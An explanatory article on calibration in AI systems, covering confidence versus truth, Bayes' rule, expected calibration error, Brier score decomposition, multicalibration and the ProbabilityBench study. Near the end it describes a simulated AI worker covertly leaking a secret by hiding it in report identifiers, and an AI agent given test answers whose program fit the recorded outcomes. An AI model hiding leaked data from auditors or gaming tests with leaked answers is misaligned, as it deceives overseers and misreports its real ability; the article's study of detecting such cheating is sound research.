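# Calibration and epistemic uncertainty in AI systems

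## Confidence, certainty and truth: the basic ideas

Many AI systems can estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the share of answers that turn out to be correct. Researchers measure it because people who rely on an AI system need to know when to doubt it. The subject draws on statistics and on epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and belief. Epistemology also raises the older question of whether a person or machine can be certain that a claim is true.

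Suppose a user asks a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) who directed the film *Fight Club*. The model correctly answers "David Fincher" and adds that it is "90% sure". Whether 90% was the correct figure is harder to settle, because it can be compared with different things. Perhaps it was too low, since the claim is true and a perfectly informed source would have given 100%. Perhaps it was exactly right, because the model gets nine in ten questions of this kind right. Or perhaps it was a stock phrase from the training text, unrelated to the model's chance of being right.

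### Truth, support, confidence and report

The exchange about *Fight Club* contains four separate things:

- Truth. Fincher either directed the film or did not. Nobody's opinion changes this, and it does not come in percentages.
- Support. The available evidence favours the answer to some degree. The film's credits favour it very strongly; a half-remembered conversation would favour it weakly.
- Confidence. This is the probability the system attaches to its own answer being correct, however anyone obtains that number.
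- Report. The model wrote the words "90% sure". A confidence that a model writes out in words or figures is its stated confidence.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) uses a puzzle to distinguish whether an answer is true from how strongly the evidence supports it. A stamp is hidden in one of three cases (yellow, white or black), and it is not in the black one. With no other information, the evidence supports the answer "it is in the yellow case" to a degree of one half. The answer is still either true or false, and a person who blurts it out may well be right despite the weak support. In another version of the puzzle, the white case is also ruled out, which makes support for the answer complete without changing where the stamp is.

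A claim can also have strong support and still be false. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess would fall within a certain number of years of the truth. US life tables determine how much support each guess has, regardless of when any particular person dies. The guess that an 80-year-old man will die within 20 years of age 88 has very strong support, but it is false for the rare man who lives to 110. The same test shows that the probability a model reports can differ from the support its guess has. On the hardest questions, which allowed a margin of only one year, the models reported an average probability of 34.2%, while the life tables gave 9.6%.

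People, too, can be more or less confident than their evidence supports. Moon's *Certainty* gives the example of Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous. He can be certain of this without any good evidence. Philosophers call this psychological certainty and distinguish it from epistemic certainty, which concerns how good the belief's standing is rather than how the believer feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on certainty describes the reverse case, in which someone's belief has the highest possible standing, but the person is unaware of this and feels less sure than the evidence warrants. An example would be a student who has proved a theorem correctly but still worries about a slip.

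A model can report its confidence accurately and still be wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the term "honest mistakes" for errors a model makes while genuinely confident. Such a model would give the same wrong answer if asked again, and its statement "I am confident" would accurately describe its own state.

The gap between confidence and report is the hardest to observe, because nobody can look up a model's confidence and compare it with what the model says. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines the gap indirectly. In its experiment, a model first answered a question and gave a confidence figure. It then had to choose between showing its answer to a fictitious user and replacing it with "I don't know". In nearly every pairing of model and test, the figure predicted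 that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is closer to a measure of the model's readiness to stand by an answer than to an estimate of correctness. If so, "90% sure" may accurately report that readiness, even though a user would take it as the chance that the answer is correct.

Researchers have proposed different standards for a model's stated confidence. Michael and colleagues want a model to report the probability that it is correct, given its own limitations and liability to error. The eleven models they tested, all released in 2024 and 2025, fell short of this standard, reporting 88% confidence on average but answering 79% of questions correctly. Yona and colleagues propose instead that a model's words should match its internal state for each specific answer. They argue that this is feasible in principle because it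 depends only on what goes on inside the model, not on the model's ability to tell truth from error. The two standards can conflict when a model would repeat the same wrong answer a hundred times and say it is confident each time. Its words would match its internal state, but its stated confidence would not match its probability of being correct. Yona and colleagues' standard may be easier to meet, but a user deciding whether to act on an answer needs to know how likely it is to be correct.

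### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability from 0 to 1. Somebody who is 80% confident of rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Betting is one way to give the number a meaning. In the simple version found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a credence of 0.8 makes it acceptable to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. (The link is loose, since a person who hates gambling may refuse the ticket at any price.)

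Betting also gives a reason why credences in a claim and its denial should add up to 1. A person with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial would pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the tickets will pay out, so the person spends $105 to get $100 back.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, and the order matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* has an example about deaths during the year 2000. Of the people who died, 57% were senior citizens. It does not follow that a senior citizen had a 57% chance of dying. There were 2.4 million deaths and 16.6 million senior citizens, so the chance that a senior citizen died was 0.57 × (2.4 / 16.6), or about 8%. That calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule:

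P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is a piece of evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". A person who receives E, and nothing else, can use the rule to learn by adopting P(H | E) as their new credence in H.

The stamp puzzle can serve as a small worked case. Start with a credence of 1/3 in each of the three cases. The news that the black case is empty reduces its share to 0, and the other two scale up until they sum to 1 again, which gives 1/2 each. Now add a complication. Suppose the person who hid the stamp is known to use the white case three times as often as the yellow one, so that the credences stand at 0.25 for yellow and 0.75 for white. A witness who names the right case nine times in ten says "yellow". The witness would say this with probability 0.9 if the stamp were in the yellow case and 0.1 if it were in the white one. Therefore

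P(yellow | witness says "yellow") = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.225 / 0.300 = 0.75.

Testimony from a witness who is right 90% of the time raises the credence to only 75%, because the white case was considered more likely beforehand. If the starting credences had been equal, the same testimony would have raised it to 90%.

How strongly evidence supports a claim depends partly on one's credences before seeing the evidence, which Bayesians call priors. They disagree about which priors are acceptable. Subjective Bayesians accept any that are internally coherent, while objective Bayesians also require priors to be free from bias, which roughly means spreading credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some. If subjective Bayesians are right, two reasonable people can share all their evidence and still disagree about whether it warrants 90% confidence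 in a claim.

### How a language model produces its answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It then picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate this with the *Fight Club* question, where the model may first pick "David" and then, with "David" now part of the text, "Fincher". The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers feed the model enormous quantities of text, and an algorithm adjusts its numerical settings step by step to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two common kinds of further training that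 use rewards. In one, human feedback determines the reward, and the model shifts toward outputs that people prefer. In the other, developers use tasks such as mathematics or coding, where an automatic check can establish whether an answer is right. When a model says it is "90% sure", it generates those words by the same process as the words "David Fincher".

### Why a probability over words is not a probability of truth

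Suppose that, right after the question, the model gives "David" a probability of 0.9. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are language models rational?* that this number estimates how likely the token is to appear next in a text, so it should not be read as 90% confidence in the claim that Fincher directed the film.

A single claim can be worded in many ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which may both be correct answers to the same question. Each takes probability away from the other because the total is fixed. A model could therefore favour Fincher over every other director and still give "David" a modest probability, because much of the rest went to "Fincher" and "The director was".

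What people write also differs from what is true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. The paper also points out that if a tenth of the population thinks the Earth is flat, a model that reproduced opinions in proportion would assert a flat Earth with full conviction in about one conversation in ten, even though the Earth does not have a 10% chance of being flat.

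Training a model to answer correctly does not close the gap between the probability it gives a word and the probability of the event the word describes, and can widen it. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model is rewarded for each correct guess. If the model always guesses heads, it is right 60% of the time. If it guesses heads 60% of the time and tails the rest, it is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The reward therefore pushes the probability of the word "heads" toward 1, while the chance of heads remains 0.6. Wagner and Abend infer that researchers who call models overconfident after comparing word probabilities with accuracy are often making a category error. They propose having the model write out a probability explicitly, although they grant that the probabilities current models write are often poor.

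This argument shows only that the two numbers need not agree. A word probability can still be good evidence about whether a claim is true, even though it is not the probability that the claim is true. On multiple-choice questions, Kumaran measured how well different signals separate correct answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' probabilities for the answer options scored between 0.62 and 0.80, while the confidence figures that the same models wrote out scored between 0.51 and 0.68.

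Researchers also disagree about whether language models have credences at all. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is by its nature defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a model that has only been pretrained are defective only if they predict text badly. On their view, such a model generally has no beliefs, though later training that rewards truthfulness might give it some. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences but regard the current evidence as inconclusive. Researchers can measure calibration without settling this dispute, because they can compare a model's probabilities with outcomes whether or not those probabilities reflect credences.

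### Three questions

The *Fight Club* exchange leaves three questions open. One is whether a system can report its certainty in a way users can rely on, such as by saying it is "90% sure". This is hard partly because uncertainty has different sources. Someone who knows everything about a coin can still be unsure how the next toss will land (aleatoric uncertainty), whereas someone unsure who directed a film lacks a fact they could look up (epistemic uncertainty).

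A further question is whether a machine, or anyone, can be certain that something is true. Fallibilists hold that a belief that could be mistaken can still be justified, or even count as knowledge. On this view, people can know who directed *Fight Club* without being infallible.

If certainty is out of reach, decisions need another basis. Someone who has heard the witness in the stamp puzzle and may open only one case must choose with a credence of 0.75 in yellow and 0.25 in white.

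## Calibration: what it measures and what it misses

One answer cannot show whether "90% sure" was the right figure. Fincher did direct *Fight Club*, and that fact fits a confidence of 0.6 as well as a confidence of 0.99. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence c that it attaches to its answers,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

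so that nine in ten of the answers with confidence 0.9 are right, and six in ten of those with confidence 0.6.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.8. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 26 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.65. If the model were perfectly calibrated, accuracy would equal confidence in each group, so it is overconfident in the first group and slightly underconfident in the second.

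### From rain forecasts to model answers

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before chatbots existed. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. It rained after only half of the forecasts in the highest band (80% to 100%) and after 7% of those in the lowest (under 20%). The forecasts helped distinguish rain from dry weather, but the forecaster needed to adjust the probabilities.

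The wording that people still quote comes from Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster is well calibrated if, of the events given a probability of 30 percent, "the long-run proportion that actually occurs turns out to be 30 percent". By then, Dawid noted, experienced weather forecasters met this standard on the whole. (Dawid's main interest was a theorem about what Bayesian forecasters must expect of their own calibration.)

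Dawid liked the standard partly because it compares forecasts with frequencies and so does not require a "true" probability of rain for any particular day. Defining one would mean choosing a set of days that were identical in every relevant respect, and Dawid doubted that forecasters would agree on the set.

The same idea applies to a model, with "the answer is correct" replacing "it rains". Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define calibration this way for neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, and add that no practical system achieves it perfectly. Applying the idea to answers adds the assumption that whoever marks them does so correctly.

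### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The 100 answers produce one point at (0.9, 0.8), below the diagonal, where the model is overconfident, and another at (0.6, 0.65), slightly above it. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so a large gap may come from very few answers.

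Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, with each group of answers weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

For the 100 answers, this gives 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.6| = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. On average, the stated figure is 8 percentage points away from its group's accuracy. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group (here 0.10).

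ECE differs from overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Across the 100 answers, mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.74. Overconfidence is only 0.04 because the excess confidence in the sixty answers and the shortfall in the forty partly cancel.

The calculation was easy because the model used only two confidence values. A model that outputs 0.912 for one answer and 0.907 for the next may never repeat a value, and one answer is not enough to estimate an accuracy rate. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins by confidence, for instance ten bins of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin.

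The choice of bins affects the result. If all 100 answers go into a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE halves to 0.04 for the same answers. If the model had got four more of the forty right, the single-bin ECE would have been zero, even though both of the model's confidence figures would have been wrong by 0.10 or more. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that errors in opposite directions within a bin can cancel out. Wide bins therefore tend to make a model look better calibrated than it is. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), an image classifier's calibration error measured about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the real error was at least twice as large.

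Narrow bins, however, hold few answers, so the accuracy in each can differ from its long-run value by chance. ECE counts every such deviation as an error, whether accuracy is too high or too low. Even a model whose confidence figures of 0.9 and 0.6 were exactly right would have an average ECE of about 0.04 on samples of 100 answers like these. The measured 0.08 is higher, but not by enough to be certain that the model is miscalibrated.

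The choice of bins matters more when language models write their confidence as a number, because they use so few different numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked models for a confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common numbers accounted for at least 78% of its replies. When so many answers have a confidence of 90, 95 or 100, a small shift in a bin's boundary can move many of them into a different bin. For one model's answers to one multiple-choice test, ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers.

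Changing the number of bins affects ECE rankings less than absolute ECE values. Dai and Wang found that several confidence scales kept the same order with 10, 15 or 20 bins. Similarly, *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that two models were better calibrated in English than in other languages at every bin count from 5 to 25. A comparison within one study can therefore be sound even if its ECE figures are rough. Comparing ECEs from different papers without checking the bins is much less reliable.

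A better estimation method can only partly avoid this problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a version of a known negative result. If a model's confidences can take every value in some interval, then any method of estimating its calibration error will be badly wrong for some possible pattern of outcomes, however much data it uses. This is because the confidences could in principle alternate between too high and too low over ranges too narrow for the sample to reveal.

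The rankECE measure does not use bins. It sorts the answers by confidence and computes, for each one, the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence. It then multiplies neighbouring differences together and averages the products. For a calibrated model, the products average to zero. Where a model is overconfident, neighbouring differences both tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive. On average, the measure never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it comes close to it unless the miscalibration is very erratic. The assumption that it is not very erratic seems mild for ordinary models.

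### The Brier score and honest reports

When Brier proposed his score, meteorologists had been arguing for half a century about how to grade forecasts. A forecaster who knew the grading scheme could do better by "playing the system" than by reporting an honest opinion, and Brier's score was meant to remove that incentive.

In its modern form, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Lower is better. (Brier added up the squared differences for both "rain" and "no rain", so the original scores are twice the modern ones.) For the 100 answers:

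- 48 right answers at 0.9 cost (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 each, or 0.48 in total
- 12 wrong answers at 0.9 cost 0.9² = 0.81 each, or 9.72
- 26 right answers at 0.6 cost (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 each, or 4.16
- 14 wrong answers at 0.6 cost 0.6² = 0.36 each, or 5.04

The total is 19.40, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.194. Half of the total comes from the twelve confident mistakes.

To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster has a credence p that an answer is right but reports q. With probability p the answer is right and costs (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it is wrong and costs q². The expected cost is

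p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster's report has no effect on p(1 − p). The other part, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The best report is therefore the forecaster's actual credence, and any higher or lower report raises the expected penalty. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Some plausible-looking alternatives to the Brier score don't reward honest reporting. If the penalty were the distance between report and outcome, without squaring, a forecaster with a credence of 0.65 would receive an average penalty of 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.455 for reporting it honestly, but only 0.35 for reporting 1. The rule would therefore reward exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.2275 for the honest report and 0.35 for the exaggerated one. Brier expected that forecasters who tried reporting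 only zeros and ones would soon learn from experience that exaggeration worsened their scores.

Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, or log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Under log loss, the penalty for a wrong answer at 0.99 is twice that for a wrong answer at 0.9 (4.6 against 2.3), while under the Brier score it is only about a fifth larger.

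A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report their actual credence, but that credence may still be poor.

### Splitting the score into three parts

A Brier score of 0.194 mixes several things together: how hard the questions were to call, how accurate the confidence figures were, and how well they separated good answers from bad. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) divides the score accordingly. Write a for overall accuracy, and for each group k write w for its share of the answers, c for its confidence and a with a subscript for its accuracy. Then

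Brier score = a(1 − a) + Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)²

The formula takes two steps to derive. First, the algebra used earlier to show that reporting one's true confidence minimizes the expected squared error also gives the average squared error within group k, which is (cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). Second, the average of aₖ(1 − aₖ) over the groups equals a(1 − a) minus the variance of the group accuracies.

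For the 100 answers, the three parts are:

- Uncertainty: 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. This depends only on the share of right answers, and it is largest when that share is one half.
- Miscalibration (meteorologists say "reliability"): 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007. It resembles ECE but squares the gaps.
- Resolution: 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.74)² + 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.74)² = 0.0054. This is the credit for sorting answers into groups whose accuracies differ.

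Together they give 0.1924 + 0.007 − 0.0054 = 0.194. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every proper score, so it does not depend on using squared error.

Suppose a forecaster gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.74. They form one group with an accuracy of 0.74, so ECE is zero. Miscalibration and resolution are also zero, which leaves a Brier score of 0.1924, better than the original model's 0.194. Yet a user can't tell from these identical confidences which answers to double-check. Dawid made the same point about a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day and is perfectly calibrated. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a related problem in language models: where accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively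 low ECE.

The lazy forecaster does need to know that accuracy will be 74%. If it still gave 74% as its confidence on a harder set of questions, where accuracy was 50%, its ECE would be 0.24.

A better use of the record is to correct the model's probabilities. Replacing each reported 0.9 with 0.8 and each 0.6 with 0.65 reduces miscalibration to zero, leaves resolution unchanged, and lowers the Brier score to 0.1924 − 0.0054 = 0.187.

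| Confidence figures | ECE | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.0054 | 0.194 |
| Always 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1924 |
| Corrected: 0.8 and 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.0054 | 0.187 |

The parts can be calculated from the last column alone. As *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* points out, miscalibration is the original score minus the corrected score (0.194 − 0.187 = 0.007), and resolution is the constant forecast's score minus the corrected score (0.1924 − 0.187 = 0.0054).

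The corrected score is a little too good, because the correction is tested on the same 100 answers it was made from. A fair test would use fresh answers. The image-classifier experiment in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* used separate data sets for making the correction, choosing the bins and measuring the error.

### Calibration and discrimination are separate virtues

Resolution is one way to measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A more common measure for language models is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For the 100 answers it is about 0.59, only a little better than chance (0.5), which is also the lazy forecaster's score. Correcting the confidence levels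 from 0.9 to 0.8 and from 0.6 to 0.65 leaves the AUROC at 0.59 because the order of the answers does not change.

A model can also discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. One that assigns 0.2 to every right answer and 0.1 to every wrong one has an ECE of 0.62. It would still be far more useful than the lazy forecaster to anyone who noticed the pattern, because reading 0.2 as "right" and 0.1 as "wrong" would remove every error. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot supply resolution.

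Whether the order of the confidence figures or their accuracy matters more depends on what the user does with them. Someone with time to check 40 of the 100 answers should check the forty at 0.6, which contain 14 mistakes. Forty answers picked at random would contain about ten. Only the order of the figures matters here, so the uncorrected ones work just as well. But someone who acts on any answer with at least an 85% chance of being right needs accurate figures. Using the uncorrected ones, that person would act on all sixty answers at 0.9, and one in five of those is wrong.

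Because the measures respond to different things, they can conflict. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, one model's ECE was worse in Chinese (0.419) than in any other language, yet its Brier score there (0.196) was nearly the best among the non-English languages. The model had largely lost the ability to answer in Chinese. For example, a model that is right 2% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.44 would have an ECE of 0.42. The uncertainty term in its Brier score would be only 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, because nearly every answer is wrong. Its Brier score would then be 0.42² + 0.02, or 0.196. The paper advises disregarding calibration figures wherever accuracy is no better than chance, which seems right. More generally, a Brier score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

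### Opposite errors in two groups

The corrected figures have an ECE of zero, but that is an average over all the questions. Suppose half of the sixty answers now marked 0.8 are about history and half are about medicine, and the model got 27 of the 30 history answers right but only 21 of the 30 medical ones. The total is still 48 out of 60, so 0.8 is correct for all sixty together, but it is too low for history, where accuracy is 0.9, and too high for medicine, where it is 0.7. The model would therefore be overconfident for a doctor who asks only medical questions, even though its overall ECE is zero.

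*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem as a matter of fairness. Its example is a lender that predicts whether people will repay a mortgage. In a community where repayment is less common, the lender could give every member the community's average probability of repayment. Its predictions for the community would be perfectly calibrated, but every well-qualified applicant there would look like a bad risk.

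Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated, up to a small tolerance, within every group in a specified collection. The groups may overlap, so one applicant can belong to groups defined by community, age and profession at once.

The collection cannot include every possible group. One possible group is all the answers that turned out to be wrong, and only a predictor that foresaw every mistake could be calibrated within it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with two cities. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that A's sunny days deserved the same forecast as B's, but nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones beforehand. The paper therefore limits the collection to groups that a computation of bounded size can pick out from the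 data available at the time of the prediction.

The algorithm starts with any predictor and looks for a group in which predictions at some probability level are off on average by more than the tolerance. It shifts those predictions toward the observed rate and repeats the search until no such errors remain. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Computing time is a more serious obstacle because in the worst case it grows with some power of that number.

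Requiring multicalibration sacrifices little accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor can come within a small margin of the best predictor in any chosen set, measured by squared error, and that where the correction changes predictions a lot, it improves them. In the example of 100 answers, giving the sixty answers 0.9 for history and 0.7 for medicine, instead of 0.8 for both, lowers the Brier score from 0.187 to 0.181. This gain is in resolution. A correction that uses only the model's figure cannot separate answers that share the same figure, but this one also uses the subject of the question, so the gain is consistent with Zhu and Ebert.

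Multicalibration offers little protection to groups with very few examples or to groups that the recorded data cannot identify. It also takes the data as given, so if past discrimination lowered a community's repayment rate, a multicalibrated predictor will reproduce the lower rate.

### Testing models where the true probability is known

All of these measures compare probabilities with outcomes, because only outcomes can be observed in the real world. A company with a 12% chance of default either defaults or does not, and neither result reveals the 12%. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this problem by asking questions about invented worlds.

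The three simulated worlds concern peer review (will a journal or conference accept the paper?), credit risk (will the company default?) and an audit of an AI worker that may be leaking a secret. Each world has a hidden state, drawn from a distribution the designers chose, and a fixed rule that turns the state into a yes-or-no outcome. A short memo describes part of the state. Many states produce the same memo, and some of them lead to "yes" and others to "no". The true probability of "yes", given the memo, is the total probability of the states that fit the memo and lead to "yes", divided by the total probability of all the states that fit the memo.

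In the audit world, the correct probability that the worker leaked a secret can be calculated by hand. The secret is one letter of the alphabet. The worker files each report under a random 16-letter identifier, and half the time it leaks the secret by overwriting one letter with it, in a position set by the type of report. Suppose the auditor knows only that the secret is one of the eight letters from a to h, and the letter in that position is h. The chance of seeing h there is 1/8 if the worker leaked the secret and 1/26 if it didn't. Since the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34, or about 0.765. A perfect reasoner who knew how the world works would report this probability, so the error in any other answer can be measured exactly.

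Dai and colleagues measure that amount by KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a true probability p and a report q it is

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability p and the reported probability q is the extra expected log loss from reporting q instead of p. It is zero only when q equals p. If the true probability is 0.765, the divergence is 0.08 for a report of 0.9 and 0.54 for a report of 0.99.

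The benchmark compared eight generative language models and eight "decision models", which return a probability directly instead of writing text. Each model received 25 example memos with their outcomes, but not the rules of the worlds, and then gave probabilities for 900 new cases per world. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in the other two worlds. Both are generative models and cost much more to run than the decision models, which supplied ten of the fourteen best combinations of price and quality. In a separate test, more examples did not reliably help. In peer review, as the number of examples rose from zero to 50, the average divergence of the decision model Jev fell from 0.248 to 0.203, while that of the generative model GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 0.199 to 0.411.

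These results come from artificial worlds and memos built from fixed phrases, so they may not carry over to real loan files or manuscripts. The benchmark's advantage is that its divergence scores do not depend on which outcomes happened to occur. For example, 24.1% of papers in these worlds are accepted, so a lazy forecaster who reports 0.241 for every paper is perfectly calibrated, but the forecaster's divergence is well above zero because the true probabilities vary from paper to paper.

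Evaluators who know the true probabilities can also detect cheating. Dai and colleagues had an AI agent write prediction programs and, in one condition, let it see the test answers. One of the programs predicted every recorded default correctly. Its expected accuracy under the true probabilities was 96.1%, below the 97.5% achievable with the best possible use of the memos.

Dai and colleagues then used the benchmark to test the measures themselves. They applied a standard estimator of multicalibration error, which sorts cases into groups and probability bins and reports the largest gap it finds, to the true probabilities. The correct result is zero. The estimated error shrank as the sample grew, but it was positive at every sample size they tried, in both of the worlds they tested. With about 50 groups and ten bins, the estimator reports the largest gap among roughly 500 combinations, and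 some of these will show a gap by chance alone. An auditor who finds a small multicalibration error in a real model therefore needs to know how large an error a perfectly calibrated model would show on the same number of cases.

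## What counts as a system's confidence

Anyone can compute an ECE or a Brier score from a list of probabilities and outcomes, wherever the probabilities came from. A language model can supply several probabilities for the same answer. It assigns one to the answer's words, it can state another in its output, and researchers can extract more from its internal calculations. These numbers often disagree, and the research literature does not settle which one should be called the model's confidence. Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, found that definitions of confidence and uncertainty vary and that some researchers use the two words interchangeably. It is also unclear whether any of these numbers is the model's own confidence or only something researchers have measured about the model.

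### Uncertain information and uncertain systems

The philosopher Luis Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, distinguishes uncertainty in the information a system holds from uncertainty as an attitude of the system itself. People can have either without the other, like Fred, who is certain about vaccines without good evidence, or the student who doubts a correct proof. (Rosa calls the two kinds "epistemic" and "subjective", but this is not what machine-learning researchers mean by "epistemic uncertainty".)

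The same mismatch can arise in a program that labels product reviews as sincere or sarcastic. Suppose the people who labelled its training data disagreed about reviews containing "Thanks a lot", making the data ambiguous. The program may still label such a review as sincere without any sign of doubt.

Rosa looks at what a system's internal states do, setting consciousness aside. On this view, storing a number between 0 and 1 is not enough for a system to have a degree of confidence. Suppose a medical program stores "this patient has flu" together with the number 0.9. If a doctor asks for the probability that the patient does not have flu, the program should produce 0.1. If it produces 1, the stored 0.9 is not working as a degree of confidence.

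This requirement matters most when one part of a system feeds another. In one of Rosa's examples, a neural network gives a claim 85%, and the rest of the system treats anything above 80% as true, so it draws further conclusions from the claim and acts on it without hedging. Rosa argues that such a system is not uncertain, because the 85% has none of the usual effects of uncertainty. One could instead say that the system is uncertain but ignores its uncertainty, which would explain what is wrong with it. Rosa grants this advantage but finds that the alternative needs an extra rule for when a system inherits the uncertainty of its parts, since a system might contain two networks, one certain and one not, and always follow the certain one.

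A chatbot resembles Rosa's example when its network gives an answer a probability of 0.6 but its text states the answer without hedging. Whether the chatbot is uncertain would then depend on what other effects that probability has, such as making the chatbot more likely to decline the question or look up the answer.

Rosa also argues that some uncertainty is not a degree of confidence in any claim. Maria, a young student, knows that the solar system has eight planets but does not yet know what any of them are. When her teacher asks which planet is the largest, she understands the question and is uncertain about the answer. Yet she has no credence in "Jupiter is the largest planet", because she has no concept of Jupiter. Her uncertainty is about a question rather than a proposition. It also need not be a belief about herself, such as "I don't know this", since small children and animals can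 be uncertain without thinking about what they know. Any measure that starts from a candidate answer will miss this kind of uncertainty.

### The probability of the answer's words

The most direct candidate for a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Because the model writes one token at a time, researchers calculate this by multiplying the tokens' probabilities. If a model assigns "David" a probability of 0.6 and then "Fincher" 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of 0.594. Adding tokens can only lower the product, so long answers tend to get low probabilities. Researchers often correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities.

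This method needs access to those probabilities, but Abbasli and colleagues note that many companies now restrict outsiders' access to their models. It also has the problem that an answer's probability is split among its different wordings. Multiple-choice questions avoid this because the model only has to produce a letter.

When a model reasons at length before answering, the reasoning often already contains the answer, so the final tokens mostly repeat it. Their probability can then be close to 1 even if the reasoning went wrong at an early step.

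### Asking the model to judge itself

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model generate an answer, showed it that answer, and measured the probability it gave to the answer being true, which they called P(True). P(True) applies to the answer as a whole, so it does not shrink merely because the answer can be worded in many ways. The model's judgements improved when it was shown several of its own answers before judging one.

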